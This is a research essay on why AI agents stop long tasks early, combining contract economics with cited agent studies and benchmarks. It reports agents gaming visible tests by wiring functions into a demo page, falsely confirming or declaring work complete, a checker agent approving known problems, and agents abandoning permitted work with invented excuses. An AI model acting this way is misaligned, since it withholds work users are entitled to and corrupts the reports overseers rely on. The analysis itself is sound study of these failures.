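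In their model, a worker divides effort between two activities. The employer can measure the first and pays α for each unit of it. Nobody can measure the second, so it earns nothing. In the simplest version, how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. The worker will then do some of both only if the last hour of each earns the same. With any α above zero, the measured activity earns more, so the worker drops the other.

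Suppose the second activity is essential, as attention to detail might be when a builder remodels a house. A bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to stop paying attention to detail, and the house would be worth nothing to the owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the owner can measure punctuality.

If the two activities compete less directly, the employer should still pay something for the measured one, but less than it is worth. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best rate is

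α = B₁ − B₂ (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder unmeasured work becomes for the worker as they do more measured work, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as they do more unmeasured work. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is 80% of C₂₂, the employer should pay 0.2 for measured work that is worth 1.

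The parallel with AI agents is fairly direct. Passing the tests is the measured activity, making the program reliable in ways the tests don't cover is the unmeasured one, and the length penalty takes the place of the worker's fatigue. Wang and Huang (2026) develop this parallel formally in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and prove that, under their assumptions, an agent will put less effort than it should into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out.

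They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because combining two tools can cause failures that neither causes alone. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 20 tools require 210. The evaluation then covers a shrinking share of these checks unless spending on it grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

However, the agent in Wang and Huang's model always uses all of its fixed supply of effort, because more effort always improves something it values. The proof is about how the agent divides its effort, and such an agent would never stop early. The model can explain early stopping only if it also includes a penalty for effort, such as a length penalty. A length penalty and a grader that misses gains are therefore more like parts of the same explanation than competing ones.

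### Where the comparison with employees fails

Training penalizes a model's effort only if the developer adds a penalty, and the developer can lower or remove it. Employers cannot stop workers from getting tired, so in this respect the problem should be easier to fix in models than in people.

But the economists' main remedy, a fixed wage, doesn't transfer to model training. It works for Holmstrom and Milgrom because they assume that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it between activities as the employer asks. In reinforcement learning, a fixed reward would make every advantage zero, and the model would learn nothing. Developers can leave badly graded tasks out of training, but the model will then bring to those tasks whatever habits it learned on others.

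Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured activities to one worker and hard-to-measure ones to another, and paying the two workers differently. A developer could likewise train separate models, but a single general-purpose model has to do both kinds of work, and what it learns from one can affect how it does the other.

The biggest difference is that employees know how they are paid and can respond when the terms change. A model gets no reward while it works for a user, and it keeps its habits from training. We can therefore use the economic model to identify what training favours, but not to predict what the trained model will do on an unfamiliar task. Wang and Huang claim only that agents act as if they were maximising such a reward. They propose testing this by checking whether an agent's use of tokens stays consistent as its budget and the prices change.

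### Agents that work to a check

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) describe an experiment at Microsoft that closely resembles the economists' case of two activities. They gave coding agents an interactive data table and asked them to rebuild it in a different web framework as a reusable library, a set of components that other programs can use. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The 222 tests checked how the table behaved on a demonstration page, but not whether the page used the library.

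In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. All six built real libraries and chose to stop with 148 to 189 tests passing. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests and see the names of the ones that failed, but not the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, and in the twelfth the agent never ran them. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had put at least one main function directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One of these seven runs produced no library at all.

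Even when the library was sound, the agents did less of the work that the tests didn't check. Without access to the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in every run and included the file needed to publish the library. When it had the tests, it did neither in any of its six runs.

These results fit the idea that agents shift effort towards whatever a check detects, and keep working for longer when it detects what is still missing. But the tests gave the agents information as well as a target, so an agent that had believed its table was finished would also have carried on once it saw a list of failures. The experiment also covers only 18 runs of one task, and GPT-5.5 neglected the library much more often than Claude did.

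The runs without the tests resemble the behaviour Fu describes. The agents relied on their own unit tests, which didn't exercise the table's interactive behaviour, and then stopped. One considered testing the table in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

Fu's explanation is that the agent tries to satisfy a grader it has imagined. In the runs Fu observed, the agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably include before writing their own easy tests. Fu calls this reward seeking, a term from research by OpenAI and the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research. A reward-seeking model forms a view of how its grader works and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards.

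This agent does some real work, but only as much as it expects the grader to check. It doesn't exploit a loophole, so a monitor that looks for tampering would find nothing. The behaviour can occur even when there is no grader, because it depends on what the agent believes. It is not always easy to tell apart from exploiting a loophole, though. In one of Fu's examples, from a DeepMind paper, an agent tests only whether a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The case looks a lot like an ordinary hack because the code is useless.

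Fu's account still depends on shallow graders in training. If graders were thorough, an agent that stopped after a few easy tests would usually lose reward, and training would discourage the habit. Fu also claims that the model reasons about the grader, but the evidence for this is thin. Fu gives no counts from the training runs, but cites an OpenAI study in which training raised the rate at which a model mentioned that it might be under evaluation from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. On capability tests, which long coding tasks resemble more closely, the rate stayed at zero. A model might guess at its grader without writing the guess down, but that would be hard to distinguish from a habit of stopping once some tests pass.

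Hidden gains also do not explain one of Greenblatt's observations well. He has seen models stop early when their whole task was to improve a number they could easily calculate themselves. The number measured every gain, so a grader could not have missed any. The models might have learned the habit on training tasks with poor graders, but they might equally have learned it from something unrelated to grading.

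## The view that early stopping has other causes

Greenblatt has suggested several causes besides the length penalty. Most of them could make models stop early even if developers had set the penalty perfectly and graders missed nothing, though some would still come from how developers train models.

### Finishing before the context window fills

When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a big task, it often stopped just before it ran out of context. He suspects that many harnesses used in training had no compaction. In such a harness, a run ends when it fills the window, and unfinished work may well score zero. Suppose a model near the limit has a 60% chance of passing if it submits now. More work would raise this to 80%, but would have a 50% chance of overflowing the window. Continuing then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 0.6 for submitting, so training favours submitting even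 without a length penalty. If the window were large enough to remove the risk, continuing would have a higher expected reward than submitting.

Greenblatt thinks this habit might carry over to harnesses that do have compaction, even when the prompt mentions it. A model might also have learned to avoid compaction because compaction hurts its performance. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) describes a test in which compressing a DeepSeek agent's context tenfold cut task completion from 83% to 66%, because the agent got less done in the same 24 turns. The harm seems to depend on where the agent keeps its work. According to *CompAct-Bench* (2026), progress saved in the agent's environment, such as edited files, depends less on a good summary than progress that exists only in the context. Most failed runs in that benchmark used up their budgets after compaction rather than failing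 early, so compaction doesn't necessarily make an agent give up.

The best-known evidence that models react to the context limit itself is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), a post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. When the model estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its estimates were very precise despite being wrong. A reminder at the start of the prompt didn't stop it from wrapping up too soon, so Cognition added another at the end.

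Cognition also fixed the problem by enabling a context window of 1 million tokens but capping usage at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally. This is close to a controlled experiment, because a length penalty depends on how many tokens a run uses, and the cap kept that number within the old limit. The main change was in the model's estimate of how much context it had. However, Cognition gives no counts, and the fix involved one model in one product.

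Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5, so strongly that compaction didn't stop it. Its engineers had to use context resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a note about the work so far. Opus 4.5 no longer showed the behaviour, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's experience of Opus 4.5, but the tasks were different. Anthropic's agent built an app one feature at a time while a second agent checked the results, whereas Greenblatt sees early stopping most on large tasks that he hasn't broken into pieces.

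This explanation fits Opus 4.6 less well, because Greenblatt often saw it stop well before nearing compaction, even with a window of 1 million tokens. He suggests that the habit may have carried over from training with shorter windows. That could be right, but the model would then be reacting to how much context it had used rather than how much was left, and a length penalty would teach it to do the same.

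Newer models still differ in how they react to a nearly full window. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for compacting their own history and warned them when they neared the limit. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave its answer at the first warning, while the other three mostly compacted and carried on. At small budgets, Opus also scored lower than it did when the harness compacted automatically, so it may have given some of those answers too soon. But it used the tool in only 4% of tasks, and it may not have learned to use such a tool well.

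The same experiment suggests that a model's habits in managing context can themselves come from a length penalty. When Devoto and colleagues removed an instruction to wait until the context window was 85% full, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token budget. Its developers had penalised overly long runs in training, and the researchers suggest that this may have taught it to save tokens even when it had room.

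Models also give up on tasks that fit comfortably within their limits. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, up to 4,095 for 12 disks. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety when the model abandoned the puzzle and claimed that it exceeded the model's limits. Such cases made up 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. Cognition had seen the problem in Sonnet 4.5 during long coding sessions, which fill much more of the context window than these puzzles do.

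Models that expressed this worry overestimated how many tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by about 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that bad estimates lead models to give up. However, they asked for the estimates after each attempt, so a model that had given up might have inflated its estimate to justify stopping. They also trained a smaller model on solutions that didn't express the worry. On puzzles with seven disks, the share of attempts that expressed it fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. Most of the puzzles the model had been abandoning were probably too hard for it.

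### One wrong decision is enough

An agent can stop early even if nothing in its reward favours stopping, because it has many chances to decide that it has finished, and one mistake ends the run. Suppose it might stop at any of 100 points, and at each one it has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the job is done. The chance of getting past all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of runs end early.

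Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic for mistakes in general. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the run, then half of all runs will have failed after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At p = 0.99 that is about 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is about 693. If early stopping works like this, it should become much rarer as models get more reliable, even if developers leave the rewards alone.

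Greenblatt tentatively thinks unreliable decisions explain only a small part of the early stopping he sees. He has told models very explicitly to be thorough, and they still often stop early. He also hasn't seen models be unreasonably thorough, which he would expect if their decisions were merely unreliable.

His point about thoroughness is weaker than it looks. A wrong decision to stop is final, but a model that wrongly decides to continue can stop at the next opportunity. If it makes that mistake 10% of the time once the work is finished, it will take about 0.11 unnecessary steps per run on average, which no user would notice. A model that often errs in both directions could therefore stop early in many runs and do almost no visible extra work.

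Other observations are harder to explain as random mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, asking the model to confirm its decision would almost eliminate them. Two confirmations, each with a 1% chance of error, would both be wrong 0.01% of the time, and only about 1% of runs would end early. Yet Greenblatt's models sometimes falsely gave the confirmation he required. In his strangest cases, the model stopped even though it had correctly determined that the stopping criteria were unmet, so it wasn't mistaken about whether the work was done. Those stops also came after little progress, whereas random mistakes would be just as common when the work was going well.

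### Notes that declare the project complete

A long project may pass through several instances of a model, each starting with an empty context window and relying on notes about earlier work. Greenblatt has often seen an instance exaggerate the quality of the whole project, or reason its way into deciding that no more work is necessary. It then writes that the project is complete, although its own job was only one part. Later instances read this and tend to keep treating it as true, even when they find evidence against it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a simpler version, in which a later instance sees how much work is already done and declares the job finished.

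Notes can also mislead by leaving things out. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes for itself without prompting, and Cognition found that it sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. An instance working from such notes could finish everything on its list without doing everything the user had asked for. A second agent may not catch this. In early versions of Anthropic's app-building harness, the checking agent would find real problems, convince itself that they weren't a big deal, and approve the work.

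These errors can build up over a project. If each of five instances has a 10% chance of writing a false "complete", and the next one always believes it, about 41% of projects will end early. Greenblatt doesn't know why instances don't get stuck just as often on the belief that much more work is required. One possible reason is that later instances can correct a false "much remains" as they keep working, while usually nobody looks again after a false "complete".

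If this explanation is right, an instance given only the original instructions and the files should keep working where one that also gets the notes would stop. The reward explanations don't predict this difference. But notes can't explain why a model stops early on its first attempt within a single context window, or why the first false note was written. Graders that accept confident summaries might explain the false note, in which case the notes would only spread an error that the rewards had caused.

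### Avoiding anything that resembles a loop

Developers train agents not to repeat the same failing action forever, and Greenblatt suggests that models may have generalised this too far and learned to leave any situation that resembles being stuck. He has sometimes seen models that seem to be trying hard to avoid loops, which is reasonable in itself.

An aversion to loops would explain why models stop after a stretch of little progress, even when their whole task is to improve a number they can calculate. A length penalty would lead to stops at the same point, because recent gains no longer seem worth the extra length. The two explanations predict different behavior when repetitive work is still producing gains. Suppose an agent has to run almost the same command 200 times with different settings, and the score keeps rising. Under a length penalty, the agent would have a reason to continue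 as long as the gains were large enough, but an aversion to loops would make it stop. For now, the evidence for this aversion is mainly Greenblatt's impressions.

### Imitating texts that end

Before reinforcement learning, language models learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Stories and reports in that text reach a conclusion. An agent's record of its own work may start to read like a nearly finished report, and the model may then write an ending because that is what usually comes next.

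Imitation fits the odd excuses that Greenblatt's models produced, such as "future work" and imaginary time constraints. Research papers often end by listing future work, and the people who write them usually have real deadlines.

Sinha and colleagues found a related effect in a simple task where models had to look up numbers and keep a running total. When the researchers filled a model's history with wrong totals, the model made more mistakes, as if it were continuing a careless person's work. But Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning makes models aim more for success than for the most likely continuation. Today's agents have had a lot of this training, so imitation probably influences them less,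 although the experiment tested arithmetic, not stopping.

If imitation contributes to early stopping, asking an agent to write a summary halfway through a task should make it more likely to stop there. There is no particular reason to expect this if the cause is a length penalty or a poor grader. If imitation contributes, the habit should also be present before reinforcement learning begins, and later training might not remove it where stopping early reduces the reward only slightly.

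### Too little practice or too little ability

Developers have good reasons to train mostly on short tasks, so a model that works for a whole day may be doing something it has rarely practised. It could misjudge when to stop even if every reward in training was right for its task. Greenblatt's main explanation also depends on short training tasks, but it also involves a penalty that is wrong for long ones. If lack of practice is the whole problem, training on more long tasks should fix it without any change to the penalty.

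Agents may also stop because long tasks are too hard for them. These tasks are often less well defined, so an agent needs good judgement to see what would count as an improvement, and some require specialised knowledge. There are also more chances for random mistakes. An agent has to divide its time well between different approaches, which models are often bad at. If an agent stops because it has run out of good ideas, it loses little by stopping and hasn't really stopped early.

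Some evidence for this comes from *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents business tasks of different lengths and measured how much a larger allowance of tool calls helped in runs that had hit a failure. The larger allowance raised the share of goals completed from 61% to 89% on the shortest tasks, but only from 51% to 57% on the longest. Inability would produce this pattern, but so would early stopping. A larger allowance doesn't help an agent that has already quit, and many agents in the study stopped with much of their allowance unused.

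Greenblatt's models made further progress when he had them continue, so inability can't explain why they stopped in those runs. It could still explain many of the stops where nobody had the model continue.

### What each explanation predicts

Habits learned from context limits or from training against loops come from training incentives, as does early stopping caused by a high length penalty. A shortage of long training tasks comes from the developer's costs more than from the reward. Imitation and unreliable decisions could occur without any reinforcement learning. None of these causes rules out the reward explanations, and several could combine in one run. For example, a model might learn an excuse for stopping from human writing and use it more often because stopping early had earned more reward.

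Three changes would help distinguish the explanations. A user can give the model far more context than the task needs, or have the harness make it continue after it tries to stop. A developer can give partial credit in training. Forcing the model to continue is a good way to test whether it stops because it can't do more, but it does little to distinguish the other explanations, since the model would make further progress under almost all of them. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation is the main cause.

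| Main cause | Ample context | Partial credit in training | Forced continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty too high | Little change | Still stops when gains fall below the penalty | Further progress |
| Grader misses gains | Little change | Works longer on whatever earns credit | Further progress, much of it in things the grader misses |
| Context limits | Far fewer early stops | Fewer early stops if runs that fill the window also earn credit | Further progress, especially with a fresh window |
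| Unreliable decisions | Little change | Little change | Further progress, then another random stop |
| Misleading notes | Fewer early stops, because fewer handovers | Little change | Further progress if the agent ignores the notes |
| Aversion to loops | Little change | Little change | Further progress if the agent tries something different |
| Imitation of human text | Little change | Little change | Further progress until the next natural ending |
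| Too little long-task training | Little change | Helps mainly if the training tasks are long | Uneven progress |
| Inability | Little change | Little change at first | Little or no progress |

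## Do models stop while more could be gained?

Greenblatt's models made further progress when he had them continue, but he is one user and mostly did not keep counts. To confirm the pattern, a study has to show that the agent stopped by choice, that it had budget left, and that more work would have improved the result. The last is the hardest to show because the extra work was never done.

It is easiest to show that an agent could have gained more when the user asked for a definite list of things. If an agent publishes 11 pages out of 81, the other 70 clearly remained to be done. But when the task is to make a program as fast as possible, nobody can tell from the final version whether another hour would have helped. Researchers therefore have much better evidence about agents that skip listed work than about agents that give up on slow improvement, even though the second behavior puzzled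 Greenblatt most.

### Listed work that agents leave undone

The largest study of listed work is the *SkillHorizon* benchmark. Liu and colleagues built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including a factory, a travel and freight company and a documentation team. In a documentation task, the agent has to reconcile, review and publish a set of pages, and later pages depend on earlier ones. A simple rule-based program completed every task with the same kind of tools, so all are feasible. The researchers measured each task's size as the number of tokens in that program's tool calls and their results. The smallest tasks have up to about 64,000 tokens and the largest about a million.

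Each agent could make as many tool calls as the program had needed, plus a margin equal to half of the calls that carried out business operations. This was usually enough, since a model that completed a task typically used only about 10% more calls than the program.

Five models each attempted every task once, for 5,250 runs in total. The table shows how much of the work they completed and how often they submitted a failing answer with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the allowance unused.

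| Task size (tokens) | Average share of goals completed | Failed final answers with little done and most of the allowance left | The same runs as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 90.4% | 5 of 206 (2.4%) | 0.5% |
| 128K | 80.0% | 21 of 406 (5.2%) | 2.0% |
| 256K | 71.0% | 79 of 518 (15.3%) | 7.5% |
| 512K | 57.5% | 191 of 609 (31.4%) | 18.2% |
| 1M | 46.8% | 381 of 706 (54.0%) | 36.3% |

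The last column is probably the better guide to how common the behaviour is, because the 54.0% leaves out the runs that succeeded. Even so, more than a third of all runs on the largest tasks ended this way. The rise doesn't depend much on the cutoff. If the cutoff is more than 40% of the allowance left, the figure for failed answers on the largest tasks is 58.9%, and if it is more than 60%, the figure is 47.5%.

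Agents rarely failed because they ran out of calls. Of the 2,826 failed runs, 2,558 ended when the agent gave a final answer, and only 169 used all their calls. But on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, most failed runs ran out of time, so how often agents quit before reaching a limit depends a lot on how generous the limit is.

The models differed greatly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.3% of the goals on the smallest tasks but only 21.3% on the largest. When it submitted a failed answer on the largest tasks, it had typically met 1.2% of the goals and had 96.1% of its allowance left. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the typical figures were 17.1% of the goals met and 53.9% of the allowance left. These two models account for about 244 of the 381 early exits on the largest tasks. The other three produced the remaining 137, about 41% of their failed answers, so the problem extends beyond these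 two models.

xAI's Grok 4.6 shows that current models can keep going for a long time. It completed 73.4% of the goals on the largest tasks and passed 52.4% of those tasks outright. In one successful run, it arranged all 256 bookings in a travel and freight task over 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which returned errors.

The clearest single case of early stopping comes from an 81-page documentation task. GPT-5.6 Sol published 11 pages, used 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls, and submitted a final answer. When the harness prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without doing more work. At about 16 calls a page, the remaining 70 pages would have taken roughly 1,100 of the 1,543 calls it had left. Later pages might have needed more calls each, but Grok passed all 30 of the largest documentation tasks, including this one, under the same kind of limit.

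That run ended before any compaction, so the model still had all of its earlier text. Confusion about the harness can't explain the stop either, because the instructions said that a final answer is not a progress report, and the harness asked for confirmation before ending any run.

However, the instructions allowed an agent to submit a final answer even if the task was incomplete, as long as it accurately reported what remained. Agents told "don't stop until all 81 are done" might have stopped early less often. The study therefore shows that models often leave listed work unfinished when allowed to, but it doesn't measure how often they would disobey an instruction to finish.

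The harness also made a big difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. When Liu and colleagues ran it on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, it passed 84% of them, compared with 18% in the main study, and its failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. Most of this improvement probably didn't come from less early stopping. In the main study, the model completed an average of 86% to 94% of the goals in finance tasks of every size. It mostly failed requirements that applied to the finished work as a whole, so there were few abandoned tasks that Codex could have helped it complete. The switch also changed the tools, the connection to the model and the method of compaction at the same time.

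### Whether more budget would have helped

On the same benchmark, allowing more calls seemed to help much less on long tasks. It raised the share of goals completed by 5.7 percentage points on the largest tasks, compared with 27.6 on the smallest. This could mean that the models were unable to do more on the largest tasks.

The average gain of 5.7 percentage points on the largest tasks doesn't show what the agents that quit would have achieved with a larger budget, because no agent received one. The researchers scored recorded runs at different cut-off points, and a run that had already ended kept the same score at every later point. The average gain is therefore small partly because some runs stopped early. If 60% of the runs had ended before the first cut-off, for example, the whole gain would have come from the other 40%, which would have improved by about 14 points on average.

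The extra work also looks more valuable when measured by whole tasks passed. On the largest tasks, the pass rate in these runs rose from 5.3% to 27.4% between the two cut-offs. Many agents that continued were finishing the last few requirements of nearly complete jobs, which adds little to the share of goals met but turns a failed result into a usable one.

Difficulty still explains part of the decline. After a goal failed a check, agents eventually fixed it 88.7% of the time on the smallest tasks and 74.1% on the largest. On the largest tasks, they tried again without success for 15.8% of failed goals and never rechecked 10.1%. Agents usually kept working on a goal after it failed a check rather than giving up, which suggests that they never began much of the missing work on long lists. They may have been unable to begin some of it, though, because one failed item can block everything that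 depends on it.

### Earlier experiments with free and fixed lengths

Before 2026, researchers had already noticed agents stopping too soon, in models that are now well behind the frontier. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models tasks that required working out hidden rules by experiment. In one task, the agent submits two five-letter sequences, sees how a fixed chain of five rules changes them, and tries to describe the rules. Agents had to take 50 steps before answering in the fixed condition, but could answer at any point in the free condition.

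This is close to a test of forced continuation, because models could not answer early in the fixed condition. On the sequence task, all five models made roughly two-thirds to three-quarters fewer tool calls when they were free to stop. Qwen3-235b went from about 99 calls to 25, and its score fell by 6.44 points.

But stopping sooner did not always lower scores. In a genetics task, where the fixed condition had 25 steps, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from about 71 to 12 when it could choose when to stop, and it scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro cut its calls from about 69 to 33 and scored around 4 points higher. In a third task, exploring a grid, three of the five models made more calls when they could choose. Luo and colleagues conclude that some models tend to finish prematurely, which is fair for the sequence task.

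Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a case of what they call impatience in *InnovatorBench*, a benchmark of 20 research tasks on language models. Agents often have to train a model and wait for the result. One agent had 21 hours left when it started a training run that would take about 10 hours. It decided that progress was very slow and its time was limited, so it killed the run to look for something faster, and the final result was worse than it could have been.

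This agent did not end its own run, and it may have had some reason to try another approach. The case is also a single trace that the researchers chose to illustrate a weakness. Still, it resembles Greenblatt's account of imaginary time constraints, since the agent had about twice the time it needed.

Wu and colleagues also compare their tasks with PaperBench, an older benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. Agents reached their best scores on PaperBench after about 1.75 hours, but took more than 11 hours on the new tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the difficulty of the new tasks and the long training runs they require. The time alone doesn't show whether, after 1.75 hours on PaperBench, the agents had quit, were still working without success, or had little room left to improve.

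### Agents that stop while a score can still improve

*AgentGA* (2026), which describes a system for machine-learning competitions, provides the most direct recent evidence on open-ended improvement. For comparison with the system, the researchers ran a single agent in each of 16 competitions and allowed it 180 scored experiments. Fourteen of the 16 agents chose to stop before using 90% of their allowance. They had typically run 22 or 23 experiments, about an eighth of the allowance.

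The agents remembered their instructions. All 14 mentioned the allowance while planning, and 13 noted in their final review that they had not used it up. Eleven said they stopped because of convergence (the scores had levelled off) or noise (the differences between scores had become too small to trust). One acknowledged that the task had asked for 180 attempts and that it had run 29, and concluded, "This is a justified early stop." Its behavior closely resembles Greenblatt's strangest cases.

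Most of the agents seem to have been improving shortly before they quit. In 11 of the 14 cases, the agent found its best score in the last fifth of its experiments. If the order of the experiments had made no difference, this would be expected in about three cases. The late gains don't necessarily mean that the agents quit too early, though, because agents may save a reliable improvement, such as averaging their best models, for the end.

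The full system repeatedly starts new agents from earlier solutions and asks each one for only three new experiments. In 11 of the 14 competitions, it scored better than the single agent had when it stopped, typically after running about 240 experiments. *AgentGA* attributes this advantage to continuing the search rather than to better use of the same budget.

Some of the advantage could be luck. The scores come from development data, which the agents use to choose between solutions, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Even if every solution were equally good and the scores differed only by normally distributed noise, going from 22 experiments to 240 would raise the best score by about 0.9 standard deviations of that noise. The system also used new agents, so its results don't show what the original agents would have found if made to continue. A cleaner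 test would resume each agent from the point where it stopped and score the result on data it had never seen.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, describe agents that stopped working even though the software kept prompting them to continue. They ran CORAL, a framework in which several coding agents work in parallel on the same problem, on a task that involved making a program run faster on a graphics chip. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run went on to consume a billion. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, even after restarts. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, they made no tool calls.

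CORAL's solutions were probably not optimal. On every task of this kind that Zhang and colleagues tested, another framework using the same model found a better solution. Their own system starts a new session for every attempt and gives each agent a specific experiment to carry out. On one of these tasks, it averaged 1,112 processor cycles, compared with 1,350 for CORAL (fewer is better).

The stalled run is an extreme example, and CORAL did not always stall. On a task that involved writing a compiler for the Lua programming language, its agents were still improving their solution after 682 million of their 700 million tokens. The solution's score had risen from 82.97 at a quarter of the budget to 90.66.

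Agents can also stop improving without stopping work. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures this for four agents on four open-ended benchmarks, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Scores on different tasks have different scales, so the researchers compare the best solutions that agents had found at each budget by rank. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each competitor i has a strength s_i and beats competitor j with probability

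s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The strengths are Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side.

They then compare one long session with spending the same tokens on several independent attempts and keeping the best. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the results, say that agents in a long session at first improve faster than independent attempts would, but later fall behind them. Past that point, a user would do better to end the session and start another. Stopping there isn't a mistake if something starts the next attempt. But if the user settles for the result of one session, the agent may have stopped when it could still have improved that result a lot.

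The easiest way to see how much agents leave behind is to compare them with people. In one AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a programming competition with open-ended scores, two agents levelled off during runs rated up to 72 hours. Human contestants kept improving for days, and the top ten overtook both agents, one of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The top ten are the people who finished best, so they probably improved faster late in the contest than most contestants did. But their results show that better solutions existed. A longer run would help an agent reach those solutions only if the agent could find new ideas, as those contestants did.

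### When more work brings no gain

On some tasks, an agent that stops early loses nothing. *VeRO* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to improve other AI agents with optimisation budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The researchers scored the improved agents on problems that Claude had not used during optimisation. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tool use, the average score rose from 0.119 at a budget of 2 to 0.195 at 8, stayed level up to 16, and fell to 0.170 at 32. On GPQA and MATH, two tests of science and maths reasoning, the size of the budget made almost no difference.

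Scores kept rising across the whole range of budgets on only one of the five tasks, a simulation of retail customer service, where they went from 0.412 to 0.528. With three runs for each budget and task, the small rises and falls could easily be noise. Still, an agent that stopped at a budget of 8 on GAIA would have done as well as one that used four times as much, and on the two reasoning tests it could have stopped almost at once.

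This makes it harder to judge agents that stop and cite convergence. In *AgentGA*, the development scores suggest these agents were often wrong. But an agent that pursues every small rise in a development score can end up with a solution that fits the development data better but works no better on other data. A user who wants the agent to use its whole budget should therefore also want a held-out score, or the extra work may only improve the fit to the development data.

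### What the stops suggest about the cause

None of these studies changed how a model was trained, so none can show that a length penalty or a poor grader caused the stops. They do provide some evidence against particular explanations.

A consistent tendency to end the run, or a belief that the remaining work is too hard, fits the early exits in *SkillHorizon* better than random mistakes about whether the work is done. Such mistakes cannot account for most of the exits, because the harness asked every agent to confirm before ending the run, and an agent would rarely make the same random mistake twice. An agent with 11 of 81 pages is also unlikely to think it has finished.

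A length penalty could produce Gemini's pattern if training also used pass-or-fail grading. Completing a long task would lower the model's total reward if the penalty exceeded the reward for passing. A model that avoided such tasks would finish small jobs and barely begin large ones, which is roughly what Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The same penalty explains GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because doing a sixth of a job would add to the penalty without earning any reward. Even without a length penalty, a model that predicted failure on large jobs would behave like Gemini too.

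Graders missing the later gains is a weaker explanation for the stops on the competition and chip-programming tasks, because the agents had a score to improve and a program to measure it. Poor graders could explain these stops only if the agents had picked up a habit of stopping early from other tasks. The same applies to those of Greenblatt's models that were improving a number they could calculate.

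The effect of starting again with a new agent is harder to interpret. A simple length penalty adds the same amount for each additional hour, so two agents with the same solution and the same prospects should make the same decision about whether to continue, even if one has just started and the other has a long conversation history. Under a penalty like Cursor's, which adds less for each additional hour as a run gets longer, the agent that has worked longer should be more willing to continue. Yet CORAL's agents, which resumed their old conversations after each restart, kept repeating their decision to stop.

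This seems to favour explanations in which earlier text affects the decision, such as misleading notes or imitation of a report that is reaching its end. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a restarted agent continues from the conversation in which it decided to stop. But their experiments don't isolate this factor, because when they removed parts of their system to see which mattered, every version still used new sessions.

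The systems that restart agents also give them smaller jobs. In *AgentGA*, the single agent's prompt differed in only one line from the prompt that the full system gave its first agents. The single agent was allowed 180 experiments and usually stopped far short of that. Agents in the full system had to run only three, and 98.2% ran at least that many. This difference would result from anything that makes a model more reluctant as a job gets longer, such as a length penalty, a lack of practice on long tasks, or a sensible doubt that the hundredth experiment would be worth running.

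## Does stopping depend on what is rewarded?

If the reward causes early stopping, changing the reward should change when a model stops. Researchers outside the large companies can't retrain a frontier model to test this, but they can tell a trained model how its work will be graded, and train small models with different length penalties.

### Telling a model how its work will be graded

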